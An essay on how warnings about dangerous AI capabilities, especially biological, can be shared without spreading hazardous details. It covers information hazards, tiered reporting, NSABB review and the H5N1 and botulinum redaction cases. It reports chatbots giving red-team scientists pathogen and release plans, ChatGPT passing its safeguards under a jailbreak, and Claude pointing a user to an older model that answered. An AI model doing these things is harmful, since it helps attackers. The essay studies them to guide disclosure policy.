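# Warning channels for dangerous AI capabilities when the details are hazardous

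## Why a warning about an AI capability can itself be dangerous

A warning channel for dangerous AI capabilities lets someone who finds that an AI model can help to do serious harm tell the people able to act, without spreading the means of doing the harm. The companies that build the most capable models test before release whether they can help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and hire outside experts to do the same. Some of what those experts find would be useful to an attacker. Biologists have argued over a similar problem with papers on pathogens for more than twenty years, while the arrangements for AI are at an early stage. A capability report is the message sent through such a channel, including any evidence, and the reporter is the person or organisation that sends it.

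In a hypothetical case, a developer hires a virologist to test a model before its release. She knows that most attempts to produce a certain pathogen fail at a particular step, and the model explains why and how to fix it. She knows from her own laboratory work that the fix is right, and she has never seen it in print. She has a transcript, and the release is three weeks away. If she writes only that the model gives expert help with a biological weapon, her readers have to take her word for it, and they may well suppose that the model was repeating a textbook. If she attaches the transcript, they can judge for themselves, but each of them then has the fix too.

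In the summer of 2025, a chatbot explained to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment, then gave him a plan for releasing it in a public transit system, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). An AI company had hired Relman to test the chatbot before release. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the company. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. Readers therefore learned what an unnamed chatbot had done, but could not judge whether Relman or the company was right about the safeguards.

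### Information hazards

The usual name for the difficulty is information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters. An attacker gets less from a transcript full of errors, so whatever the virologist does to show that hers is correct also shows that it is worth stealing. (Errors do not make a text harmless. One scientist told The New York Times that 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus, not all of them accurate, could still have helped someone with malicious intent a good deal.)

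Three of Bostrom's many types of information hazard apply to capability reports. A data hazard is specific data that is dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the correction in the virologist's transcript. An idea hazard can exist without any details, because demonstrating that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that others will try and succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a particularly potent idea, even one already in print. Attackers have a vast number of possible methods to search through, and they can use experts' worries to find the effective ones.

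Publicly available information can still pose an attention hazard, which weakens a common reply from developers. A Google spokesperson told The New York Times that chats in which the company's Gemini model discussed biological threats contained publicly available information and were not harmful. Public availability does remove much of the data hazard. But in one of those chats, Gemini had ranked pathogens by the damage they could do to livestock industries, which spared a potential attacker the work of searching for the most damaging ones.

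A warning can do harm even if it contains no technical details. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recount that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that such weapons must be useful and developed its own. They also recount that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a programme. Two episodes cannot show how often this happens.

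The size of a hazard also depends on who is likely to misuse the information, a factor that Lewis and colleagues add to Bostrom's types. If the plausible attackers are few and highly skilled, they have probably already made any easy discovery, so sharing it mostly helps defenders. If they are many and unskilled, most of them might never reach even an easy insight alone. People disagree about which attackers AI could help. In 2025 several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist who spoke to The New York Times, doubted that a do-it-yourself attacker could build a virus with a chatbot's help and worried about experienced ones. Evaluators could therefore grade the same transcript differently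 depending on which view they hold.

### The layers of a capability report

The virologist can disclose part of the forty pages without releasing all of them. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out that AI laboratories can vary what they release, to whom and when, and a capability report can be divided in the same way. The fullest attempt to do this for biology is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Forum assigns each kind of information to the public, to trusted networks of experts and agencies, or to the few parties who must fix the problem. Commercial interest plays some part in the scheme, because one of the stated reasons for keeping training data private is that the data are proprietary.

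At a minimum, a warning reveals that the capability exists. That is enough for a developer to postpone a release and for a rival to test its own model for the same capability. An attacker also learns that an attempt is worth making and, if the reporter names the model, which model to use. Some public warnings, such as the December 2026 warning about weaknesses in cryptography, reveal little more than this. The Frontier Model Forum favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but advises against publishing which model has an exploitable flaw that could significantly raise biological risk. These recommendations conflict when a released model has such a flaw.

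A defender also needs to know the domain and the severity to decide whether to call a virologist or a network engineer, and how fast, but those details narrow an attacker's search. The Forum would publish the general field and an overall risk level. It would share the full threat model (who might attack, and how) only among trusted experts, or keep it mostly private where the potential harm is very great.

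Test scores give an attacker little beyond a hint about which model to use, but they let a defender compare a model with human experts and earlier models, provided that the tester explains what the scores mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard with 28 criteria, describes an imaginary multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert laboratory skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it has that skill, because answering such questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work. Averages can also hide the worst case, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum score to be informative too, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

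The fourth layer is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and training a tester uses to get a model to show a capability. Experts disagree about whether to publish these methods. Without them, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether a model lacks a skill or its testers did not try hard enough. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that single techniques can raise a model's scores to the level of much larger models. But a method that works for one dangerous question may also work for many others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but excludes methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities as possibly too sensitive to share. Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted to publish elicitation methods, while others did not. The Forum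 put the details in its middle tier and suggested that testers publish the hours they spent and the general principles they used.

The model's outputs are the strongest evidence and also the clearest data hazard. An expert who reads the virologist's transcript can see that the correction is right, and the developer can use it to build a filter. An attacker who reads it gets the same information without having to use the model. McCaslin and colleagues show what a redacted version might look like, with the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps blacked out. They leave in the approximate length of each missing passage and the difficulty of the question relative to the rest of the test. A reader can tell that the answer was long and specific, but has to trust someone else's judgment that it was correct.

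The last item is access to the model itself. A checker who can ask it new questions can find out whether the transcript was a fluke. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access (asking questions and reading answers), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals, with some further training allowed) and white-box access (a full view). Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a capability. It also makes a leak or a dishonest tester more dangerous, especially with a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests and lets whoever holds it produce as many transcripts as they like.

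### How an AI report differs from a biology paper

Much of the experience with hazardous findings comes from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research of concern. This is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The board's advice is not binding. Its best-known case is a pair of papers on H5N1 bird flu that it reviewed in 2011.

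That experience transfers only in part. Removing a method from a biology paper hides it until somebody repeats the experiment. Redacting a transcript protects much less, because anyone with the same model can ask again. When journalists at The New York Times tried a standard technique for getting past safeguards, ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus that had featured in a White House demonstration nearly three years earlier. In another test, Anthropic's Claude refused questions about an agricultural microbe but suggested switching to an older version, which answered in detail. (Anthropic said the switch was intentional, since its older models were less likely to provide harmful information.) Containing an AI hazard therefore requires restricting the model as well as the document. Before release, defenders have an advantage they lack with a natural virus, because the developer can keep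 the model off the market.

Several laboratories may also reach the same finding at about the same time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all in 2025, as examples of developers that could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than finding one, and near-simultaneous discoveries happen in biology too. Still, when rivals are building similar systems, one company's silence keeps a finding secret for less time than it would with a rare experiment, and it leaves the other companies without a warning they could use.

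The biggest difference between biology and AI is who controls the evidence. A biologist usually has her own data and sends them to a journal that did not pay for the work. An outside tester of an AI model works on the developer's system, under the developer's contract, for as long as the developer allows. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside groups, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Another evaluator, METR, had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's. What a government learns can also depend on the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to "aim to share relevant information" with authorities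 about a model that poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, and notes that the company decides what to share.

### The four jobs of a channel

A warning channel has to receive reports, check them, prompt someone to act and contain the hazardous details. An organisation can easily do one of these and neglect the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them. These tasks also interfere with each other, which is a harder problem.

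Suppose the virologist's first message contains only the model's name, the field, and a claim that the danger is severe. This is the safe way to write when she doesn't know who reads the inbox, but it also makes her message look like every other alarm there. The more widely a channel invites reports, the more of these alarms it will receive.

Someone then has to check her claim, which means reading the correction. Experts disagree about such material even when they can read it. When scientists showed The New York Times more than a dozen worrying chats, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that these lacked the detail to let anyone cause harm, and Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic spoke of "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what an attacker would need. Excessive secrecy can let an error persist. Lewis and colleagues describe how researchers in 2013 announced a new type of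 botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, but withheld its sequence, so few groups could work on it. Once other laboratories had the strains, they contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Checking claims about AI may also carry legal risk. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report of 2026 that researchers who study how AI can help with weapons, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties.

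The virologist has three weeks, and if the developer waits for a full review, the model may be public before the review is finished. But if the developer stops the release on her word alone, any mistaken tester can stop any release. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about the degree of hazard is usually a reason for caution. In her case, though, caution about the transcript makes caution about the model harder to justify, because the less she shows, the weaker the case for delay.

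If the developer does nothing, the person who raised the warning can go to a government, then to other developers, then to a journalist, but at each step more people learn more. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has shared some of his chats with the press and withheld others. He is one of several scientists who fear that articles could give attackers a road map but hope that public scrutiny will make companies fix their products. The people running a warning channel also can't always tell which recipients are safe. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic shut down work by scientists using its models because it could not determine whether their research was legitimate.

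Wasil and colleagues offer a reason to contain information first: nobody can take back a disclosure, while a laboratory that withholds something can still release it later. This is a good argument for withholding the forty pages, but a weaker one for withholding the whole warning, because the chance to stop the model before release expires in three weeks. Bostrom, who takes the hazards seriously, also observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and here the developer that holds the evidence may have the most to gain from silence.

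## Deciding which details to withhold

The virologist has three weeks and needs a way to sort her forty pages. Biologists with a similar problem have had a written procedure since 2007, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) published questions for researchers, reviewers and editors. The board later used those questions on the H5N1 papers and published a revised version in 2012.

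### The NSABB's procedure

NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* starts from a presumption of openness, with restriction as "the rare exception rather than the rule". An assessor describes the information and how new it is, then considers whether someone could directly misuse it against public health, agriculture or the environment, and whether it exposes a weakness in a country's preparedness. The assessor also considers how soon the misuse could happen and whether the public would misunderstand the information or panic. If the assessor finds no risk, the assessment ends there.

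Otherwise the assessor turns to a parallel list of benefits, including uses in public health or agriculture, a solution to a known vulnerability, and value to other scientists. The assessor again estimates how soon each would arrive, since a benefit ten years away may not make up for a risk next month. There is no formula for weighing the benefits against the risks. The question about public alarm deserves some suspicion when the assessor is a company with a product to protect, because the company could use that question to justify silence about almost anything.

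The outcome need not be a plain yes or no, because the assessor can change three things:

- **Content.** The authors can publish the work as it is, add context such as the safety measures they took, or remove details. The board suggests trying to "decouple" the dangerous material from the useful science.
- **Timing.** They can publish at once or wait until some agreed condition holds.
- **Distribution.** They can give the work to everyone, to selected people who need it, or to nobody outside.

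According to the 2007 text, most journals cannot limit who reads them, but limited distribution might make sense early in a project if health or security experts need to start on countermeasures before a wider audience learns of the work. The virologist is in much the same position.

By November 2012 the board had inserted a stopping rule between the risks and the benefits. NSABB's *Draft Report for discussion by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), a set of slides, attributes the new step to the board's experience of reviewing manuscripts. The full version is in NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). The assessor pauses to consider whether the work gives bad actors enough information to pose a threat that would:

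- cause severe harm
- put large populations at risk
- require little or no additional information
- face no adequate countermeasures
- require only readily available materials
- require little expertise or technology
- be possible now or in the near future.

For a finding like that, the decision is "do not communicate", and the assessor does not go on to consider the benefits. The board expected such cases to be very rare.

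For less extreme cases, the report lists four attributes that may justify changing how researchers communicate a result: the research produces viral strains that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals; the harm could come in the near term; countermeasures are missing, weak or vulnerable; and misuse would require little further information and only readily accessible skill and materials. These attributes cover the same ground as the seven conditions, but the board applies them more loosely. A study need not have all four, and one can be decisive. If the possible harm is great enough, for instance, it matters less how soon it could come.

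The board admits that each attribute requires judgment. Results in laboratory animals may not carry over to people, and the board does not specify how long "near-term" is. Two competent assessors can therefore follow the procedure and still disagree, though the attributes let them identify what they disagree about. The board's own members, for example, split 12 to 6 over one of the H5N1 papers.

### How rarely the criteria have applied

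A federal policy of March 2012 required agencies to review their projects for dual-use research of concern (DURC). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, found 785 projects that involved the agents the policy covered, 381 at outside institutions and 404 in its own laboratories. It designated 10 of them, or about 1.3%, as DURC. Withholding details is rarer still. The NSABB holds that researchers can responsibly communicate most DURC, and it called its 2011 advice to redact the H5N1 papers unprecedented.

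These figures are a poor guide to how many capability reports will need redaction. Most biologists in the NIH count were trying to answer a scientific question, and the danger was a by-product. Testers hired to look for dangerous capabilities should expect to find them more often.

In its first well-known decision, by contrast, the board supported open publication. In September 2005 it reviewed two manuscripts, one by Terrence Tumpey and colleagues and one by Jeffery Taubenberger and colleagues, on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. *Science* and *Nature* published the work that October. Misuse could plainly have caused severe harm, but the case for restriction was weak on the fourth attribute because few laboratories at the time could have rebuilt a virus from its published sequence. Making viruses from sequences has become much easier since,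 and nobody can withdraw the papers.

A few months earlier, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published a paper over the government's objection. In it, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled a terrorist attack on the US milk supply with botulinum toxin. The Department of Health and Human Services had asked the journal not to publish the paper because it feared the paper would guide terrorists. The journal delayed publication while its editors heard the officials' case. In an accompanying editorial, Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, argued that the important facts were already easy to find and that publication would help defenders.

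Alberts's argument is stronger for milk than it would be for an AI model. Many dairies, processors and regulators had a part in protecting the milk supply, and publication was a practical way to reach them all. If an unreleased model has a flaw, the developer is the obvious one to fix it, and the virologist can write to the developer privately.

### US policy in 2026

The US government now relies more on refusing to fund the riskiest experiments. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), dated 20 July, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. One outcome is making an agent more transmissible. Another is reconstituting an extinct agent, which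 would seem to cover the 1918 work. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules depended on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy depends on the possible consequences of the research.

Projects that could lead to one of the seven outcomes go to a new independent review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days. The policy sets out responsibilities in detail but assigns none to the NSABB, so the board's remaining role is unclear. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance. A suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function work continues until they do and the new review is in place. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).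 CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a public statement in which the microbiologists' society ASM objects that shutting down the policy's broad categories of research would impede the response to future outbreaks.

U.S. Government policy sets few requirements for publication. Funded institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and journals "could consider" a stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern, although the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. The virologist only asked a model questions, so the funding ban does not apply to her work. The policy also gives her no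 procedure for deciding which pages to withhold.

### Applying the four attributes to a capability report

She can still apply the board's criteria to the report one layer at a time. Knowing that the model has the capability is of little direct use to an attacker, who would still need nearly all the knowledge and skill. The same is true of knowing the general field, the severity rating and the test scores. She could publish all of these if she considered only the four attributes. But the attributes concern what someone could do with the information, so they don't cover the attention hazard, which she has to consider separately.

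Her prompts are harder to classify. They may contain no dangerous biology, but anyone who can use the model can get the rest of the information by asking it one question. The fourth attribute hardly applies while only the developer has the model, but it will apply in three weeks if the release goes ahead.

The transcript contains the correction itself, but this probably doesn't trigger the stopping rule, because the correction solves a single step and a novice would still need the materials, equipment and skill for every other step. For an experienced virologist, it might be the only thing missing. So the answer depends on which attacker she has in mind, and the board's criteria don't specify one. If she takes the expert seriously, the sensible choice is limited distribution, with only the developer and a few competent checkers allowed to read the transcript. Giving someone access to the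 model itself is closer to giving them the dangerous capability than to giving them information about it.

The first attribute also needs rewording, because the board wrote it for research that creates new viral strains, which a transcript does not do. It should instead cover how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do, which is harder to establish than whether a virus spreads between ferrets.

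Countermeasures are harder to judge. In public health they are mostly things like vaccines and drugs, which can take years to develop but protect people however the attacker learned the method. For an AI model, the fastest countermeasure is often a safeguard, such as a filter on its answers, or a postponed release. A developer might have a filter working within the three weeks, but it would only stop people who ask that model, not someone who has read a leaked transcript or runs a copy of a model whose weights are public. The virologist therefore has to judge the countermeasures for the model separately from those for the disease.

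The NSABB suggests that researchers might delay releasing a finding until countermeasures are ready. That works fairly well for her prompts, which can be published with little risk once the developer has blocked them and someone has checked that they fail on other models too. It works badly for the transcript, which stays just as dangerous after the model is fixed. Nobody can apply "do not communicate" literally here, because the developer is best placed to act and needs to read the correction in order to block it.

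Ease of misuse changes too quickly to decide only once what to withhold. The board told assessors to allow for the rapid spread of technology, and the 1918 sequence shows why. With AI, the change can come with the next model release. A redacted transcript may be safe today because few readers could fill in the gaps, but unsafe once a newer model can fill them in for anyone. Conversely, if a public model starts giving the same correction to everyone who asks, secrecy protects very little and mostly keeps defenders uninformed. A decision to withhold should therefore have a review date, and a major model release is a natural one. Publication can't be undone, so it deserves more caution than current models alone would suggest.

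### What AI reporting standards allow

Standards for reporting AI tests mainly address a different complaint, that outsiders see too little. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM as a checklist of what third parties need to review a test, and their blacked-out sample question shows how a developer can meet such a standard without printing the dangerous parts. Reed and colleagues (2025) used STREAM in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to examine the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts improve testing methods. But the first version of STREAM focuses on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions, and the virologist's long conversation with a model does not fit that format well.

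The Frontier Model Forum marks many entries in its three tiers with an asterisk to show that the tier may change with the results. Task examples, the names of the models tested and even the main findings carry the asterisk, while public benchmark results and a study's limitations do not. This brings the scheme closer to the NSABB's, since a worse result can justify more secrecy. But if a company that usually publishes its main findings leaves them out, an attentive reader can guess why. Companies could avoid this by always publishing an overall risk level and varying only the supporting detail.

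*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators document their metrics, datasets and protocols. The Frontier Model Forum favors keeping private datasets private. An evaluator can do both by describing a dataset without releasing it, but readers then have to trust the description.

It also matters who applies the standard. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk before release, has published reports separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5. An evaluator that can do this has to decide for itself which hazardous details to withhold, and a developer cannot hide a finding just by leaving it out of its own report.

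### Who should decide

Other testers may have found the same correction, and each may be wondering whether to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts on a personal judgment of whether the step would help. These judgments contain errors, and the step goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic member favours it, so the group acts more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate wins and may well have paid too much.

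Suppose that publishing the correction would do more harm than good, and that each of five laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With twenty laboratories, the chance of publication would rise to about 88%. If the five laboratories voted instead, and published only when at least three agreed, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall below 1%.

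That is a strong argument for deciding jointly, but the calculation assumes that publishing is a mistake. If publishing would do good and each laboratory has a 60% chance of seeing this, at least one will almost certainly publish (99%) when they act separately. The chance of publication drops to 68% with a majority vote, and to 8% if every laboratory has a veto. Joint decisions therefore favour silence, much more under a veto than under majority rule. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether wrongly publishing or wrongly withholding would be worse.

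Both calculations also assume that the laboratories err independently. Laboratories that read the same papers and employ people with the same training will often make the same mistake. The risk from separate decisions is then smaller than 41%, and a vote removes less of it.

The historical evidence does not clearly favour conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not support their principle. Another essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the effect weakens when people learn from what others do. A laboratory that knows four others have kept quiet about the same finding should take their silence as a reason for doubt. With hazardous findings, though, a laboratory usually can't tell whether others are silent because they judged the finding too dangerous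 or because they never made it.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but a developer with a flaw in its own product has an obvious reason to prefer silence. Five developers voting on warnings about each other's models might all find reasons not to issue them. A joint decision would be more credible if some of the people making it had no financial stake in any model.

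Consultation also spreads the hazard if every participant has to read the transcript. Laboratories can avoid part of that without exchanging any prompts if they agree on general rules in advance, such as whether to publish prompts that work against several companies' models. The virologist has good reason to want other people's agreement before she publishes the correction, because nobody can take it back once it is public. She should not need their agreement to tell the developer that the model is dangerous. If every colleague could veto that warning, one nervous colleague could delay it until after the release.

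## Publishing findings with the details removed

Redaction means removing specified details from a document and releasing the rest. It is meant to warn the public without giving an attacker the method. Biologists planned to redact the H5N1 papers in 2011 but ended up publishing them in full. In 2013 a medical journal printed two redacted papers about a toxin, and other scientists took more than a year to show that the toxin was less dangerous than the papers claimed.

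### The H5N1 papers

By early 2012, about 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu had died. Few people had caught it, though, and it did not spread easily between them. Some experts thought it never would, since it had not in 15 years. In 2011 two teams produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam modified H5N1 itself, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin used a hybrid of H5N1 and another flu virus. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September 2011 and then to journalists, according to Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. His main finding was therefore public about two months before the NSABB gave its advice.

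The teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the board to review them. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained why in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals until the teams showed that it could, and governments could now prepare. But the details might help a person, an organisation or a government to make a similar virus, and the members judged that this potential harm outweighed the benefit of publishing them.

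Both journals agreed in principle, provided the US government found a way to get the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them, as Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Bruce Alberts, who had defended the milk paper in 2005, was by then the editor of *Science*. He was surprised to learn that no such mechanism existed, according to CIDRAP's *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies* (2012).

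In January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from both journals and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They discussed who would qualify to see the missing details, who would decide, and whether the details would stay confidential. They concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, because nobody could set up a system for sharing the details as quickly as public health required. Some participants added that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts anyway, since neither team had used new methods.

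The group preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay, during which the WHO and others would explain the work to the public. NSABB chair Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, head of the US institute for infectious diseases, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). A vote for openness was more likely because the participants were mainly flu researchers and because, as the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman pointed out, the WHO had a fragile agreement on sharing virus samples to protect. But everyone, including Keim and Fauci, agreed on the practical question of a quick access system.

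The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The vote on Fouchier's paper was 12 to 6 in favour of recommending publication of the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The government accepted the advice on 20 April, and the journals published the papers in May and June.

### Why the board changed its advice

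The twelve members who approved Fouchier's paper thought the revised text would not let anyone do harm soon. They read the data as showing that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected health officials to use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and to choose strains for vaccines. And they worried that other countries would cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic if they saw the United States as holding back health information.

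The other six believed that Fouchier's data would help an attacker immediately. They thought his modified viruses were about as harmful as the natural strain, which is often fatal in people. They also expected less benefit, because wild viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and looking for the laboratory's mutations could then distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

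Much of this disagreement was about how to interpret the ferret experiments. Fouchier explained in February that the ferrets died when his team put very high doses deep into their airways, but not when they caught the virus from each other. According to Fauci, most people at the Geneva meeting had thought that every infected ferret died. The majority could reasonably conclude that the virus was less dangerous than they had feared. The minority compared it with its parent strain, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Both interpretations fit the data, and researchers could not test the virus on people to find out which was right.

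The board had more information in March than in December. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) describes a revised manuscript from Fouchier that made the ferret results clearer and had more space to discuss the benefits. Members also saw unpublished evidence about the spread of wild H5N1, and Keim (2012) told a Senate committee that they had received a classified briefing involving the National Intelligence Council. According to KFF Health News' *Discussion Of NSABB Recommendation To Publish Controversial Bird Flu Studies To Continue*, Keim denied that the board had reversed itself, saying it had "new information, confidential information" about the benefits.

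The board's options had also changed. Six current and former board members and journal editors recall in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) that the board learned redaction was not feasible, partly because of export-control rules. The journals would have to publish all of the methods and results or none of them, so a member who still thought redaction best had to choose between two options that the whole board had passed over in December.

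The board still considered both papers to be dual-use research of concern, and members on both sides of the vote still wanted a way to share sensitive details with selected people.

This makes the March vote hard to use as evidence about redaction. If the ferret data persuaded the members, then redaction had been unnecessary for these papers. If they voted for publication because there was no access system, then redaction might have been right but nobody had prepared for it. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted, since part of the new evidence was secret. (One of the six, Michael Osterholm, also complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication, which they denied.)

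The board still said that Fouchier's paper should not include any additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. Osterholm had mentioned in a leaked letter that Fouchier told the board about a further finding not in the manuscript. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggested this might be the same information, but Osterholm declined to confirm it. So the journals published the revised manuscripts in full, but not everything Fouchier had told the board. Osterholm thought the board had only postponed the problem until the next manuscript.

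### The botulinum toxin papers

Nobody published a redacted H5N1 paper, so that case doesn't show what happens after redaction. The botulinum case shows more about this, and Lewis and colleagues use it as an example of secrecy letting an error persist.

In October 2013 Jason Barash, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported that a sample from a baby with botulism contained the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, which they called type H. In their tests on mice, none of the antitoxins for the seven known types neutralised it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally makes authors deposit gene sequences in a public database, but waived the rule at the team's request. The plan was to publish the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*.

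One of the journal's reviewers had advised against this. The reviewer wrote that the paper had little value for medicine, public health or biodefence without the sequence, and that it would be better to wait a year or two and publish everything. Fouchier made the same point to Branswell, asking, "Why rush now?" The editors replied that other scientists needed to know promptly. Their case was fair, since doctors might encounter a poison that apparently had no treatment. According to Scientific American, California officials also suggested that even partial publication would speed up work on an antitoxin.

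Readers had to take the missing part on trust, and the journal's editors wrote in an editorial that a US government committee had reviewed and approved the manuscripts. But Korch (2014), a health department official, wrote in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had never recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had also told the media that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld, and later admitted this was wrong.

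The editors did not intend to keep the data from reputable scientists. When a journalist asked whether people developing countermeasures would get the missing information, the editor David Hooper replied, "That was our understanding, yes", according to WKNO FM's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2013). Access actually depended on Arnon, and NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) documents whom he turned away:

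- **The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)** first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 and received it in January 2014.
- **Other federal officials** asked for it at a meeting in May 2012, to test existing treatments. That September an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that, if all he could expect was more letters, he would "simply declare defeat".
- **Andreas Rummel** of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence, or even part of it, which would have helped laboratories to recognise the toxin in patients. He says Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin.
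- **Eric Johnson**, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, asked for the strain or the sequence and received neither.

Arnon worried, with some reason, that anyone could demand the sequence under California's public records law and that hackers would look for it, so his team deleted emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives. But the same person had made the discovery, judged how dangerous it was and decided who could check it. In a letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014), Johnson objected that other laboratories could not evaluate a claim of novelty without the material.

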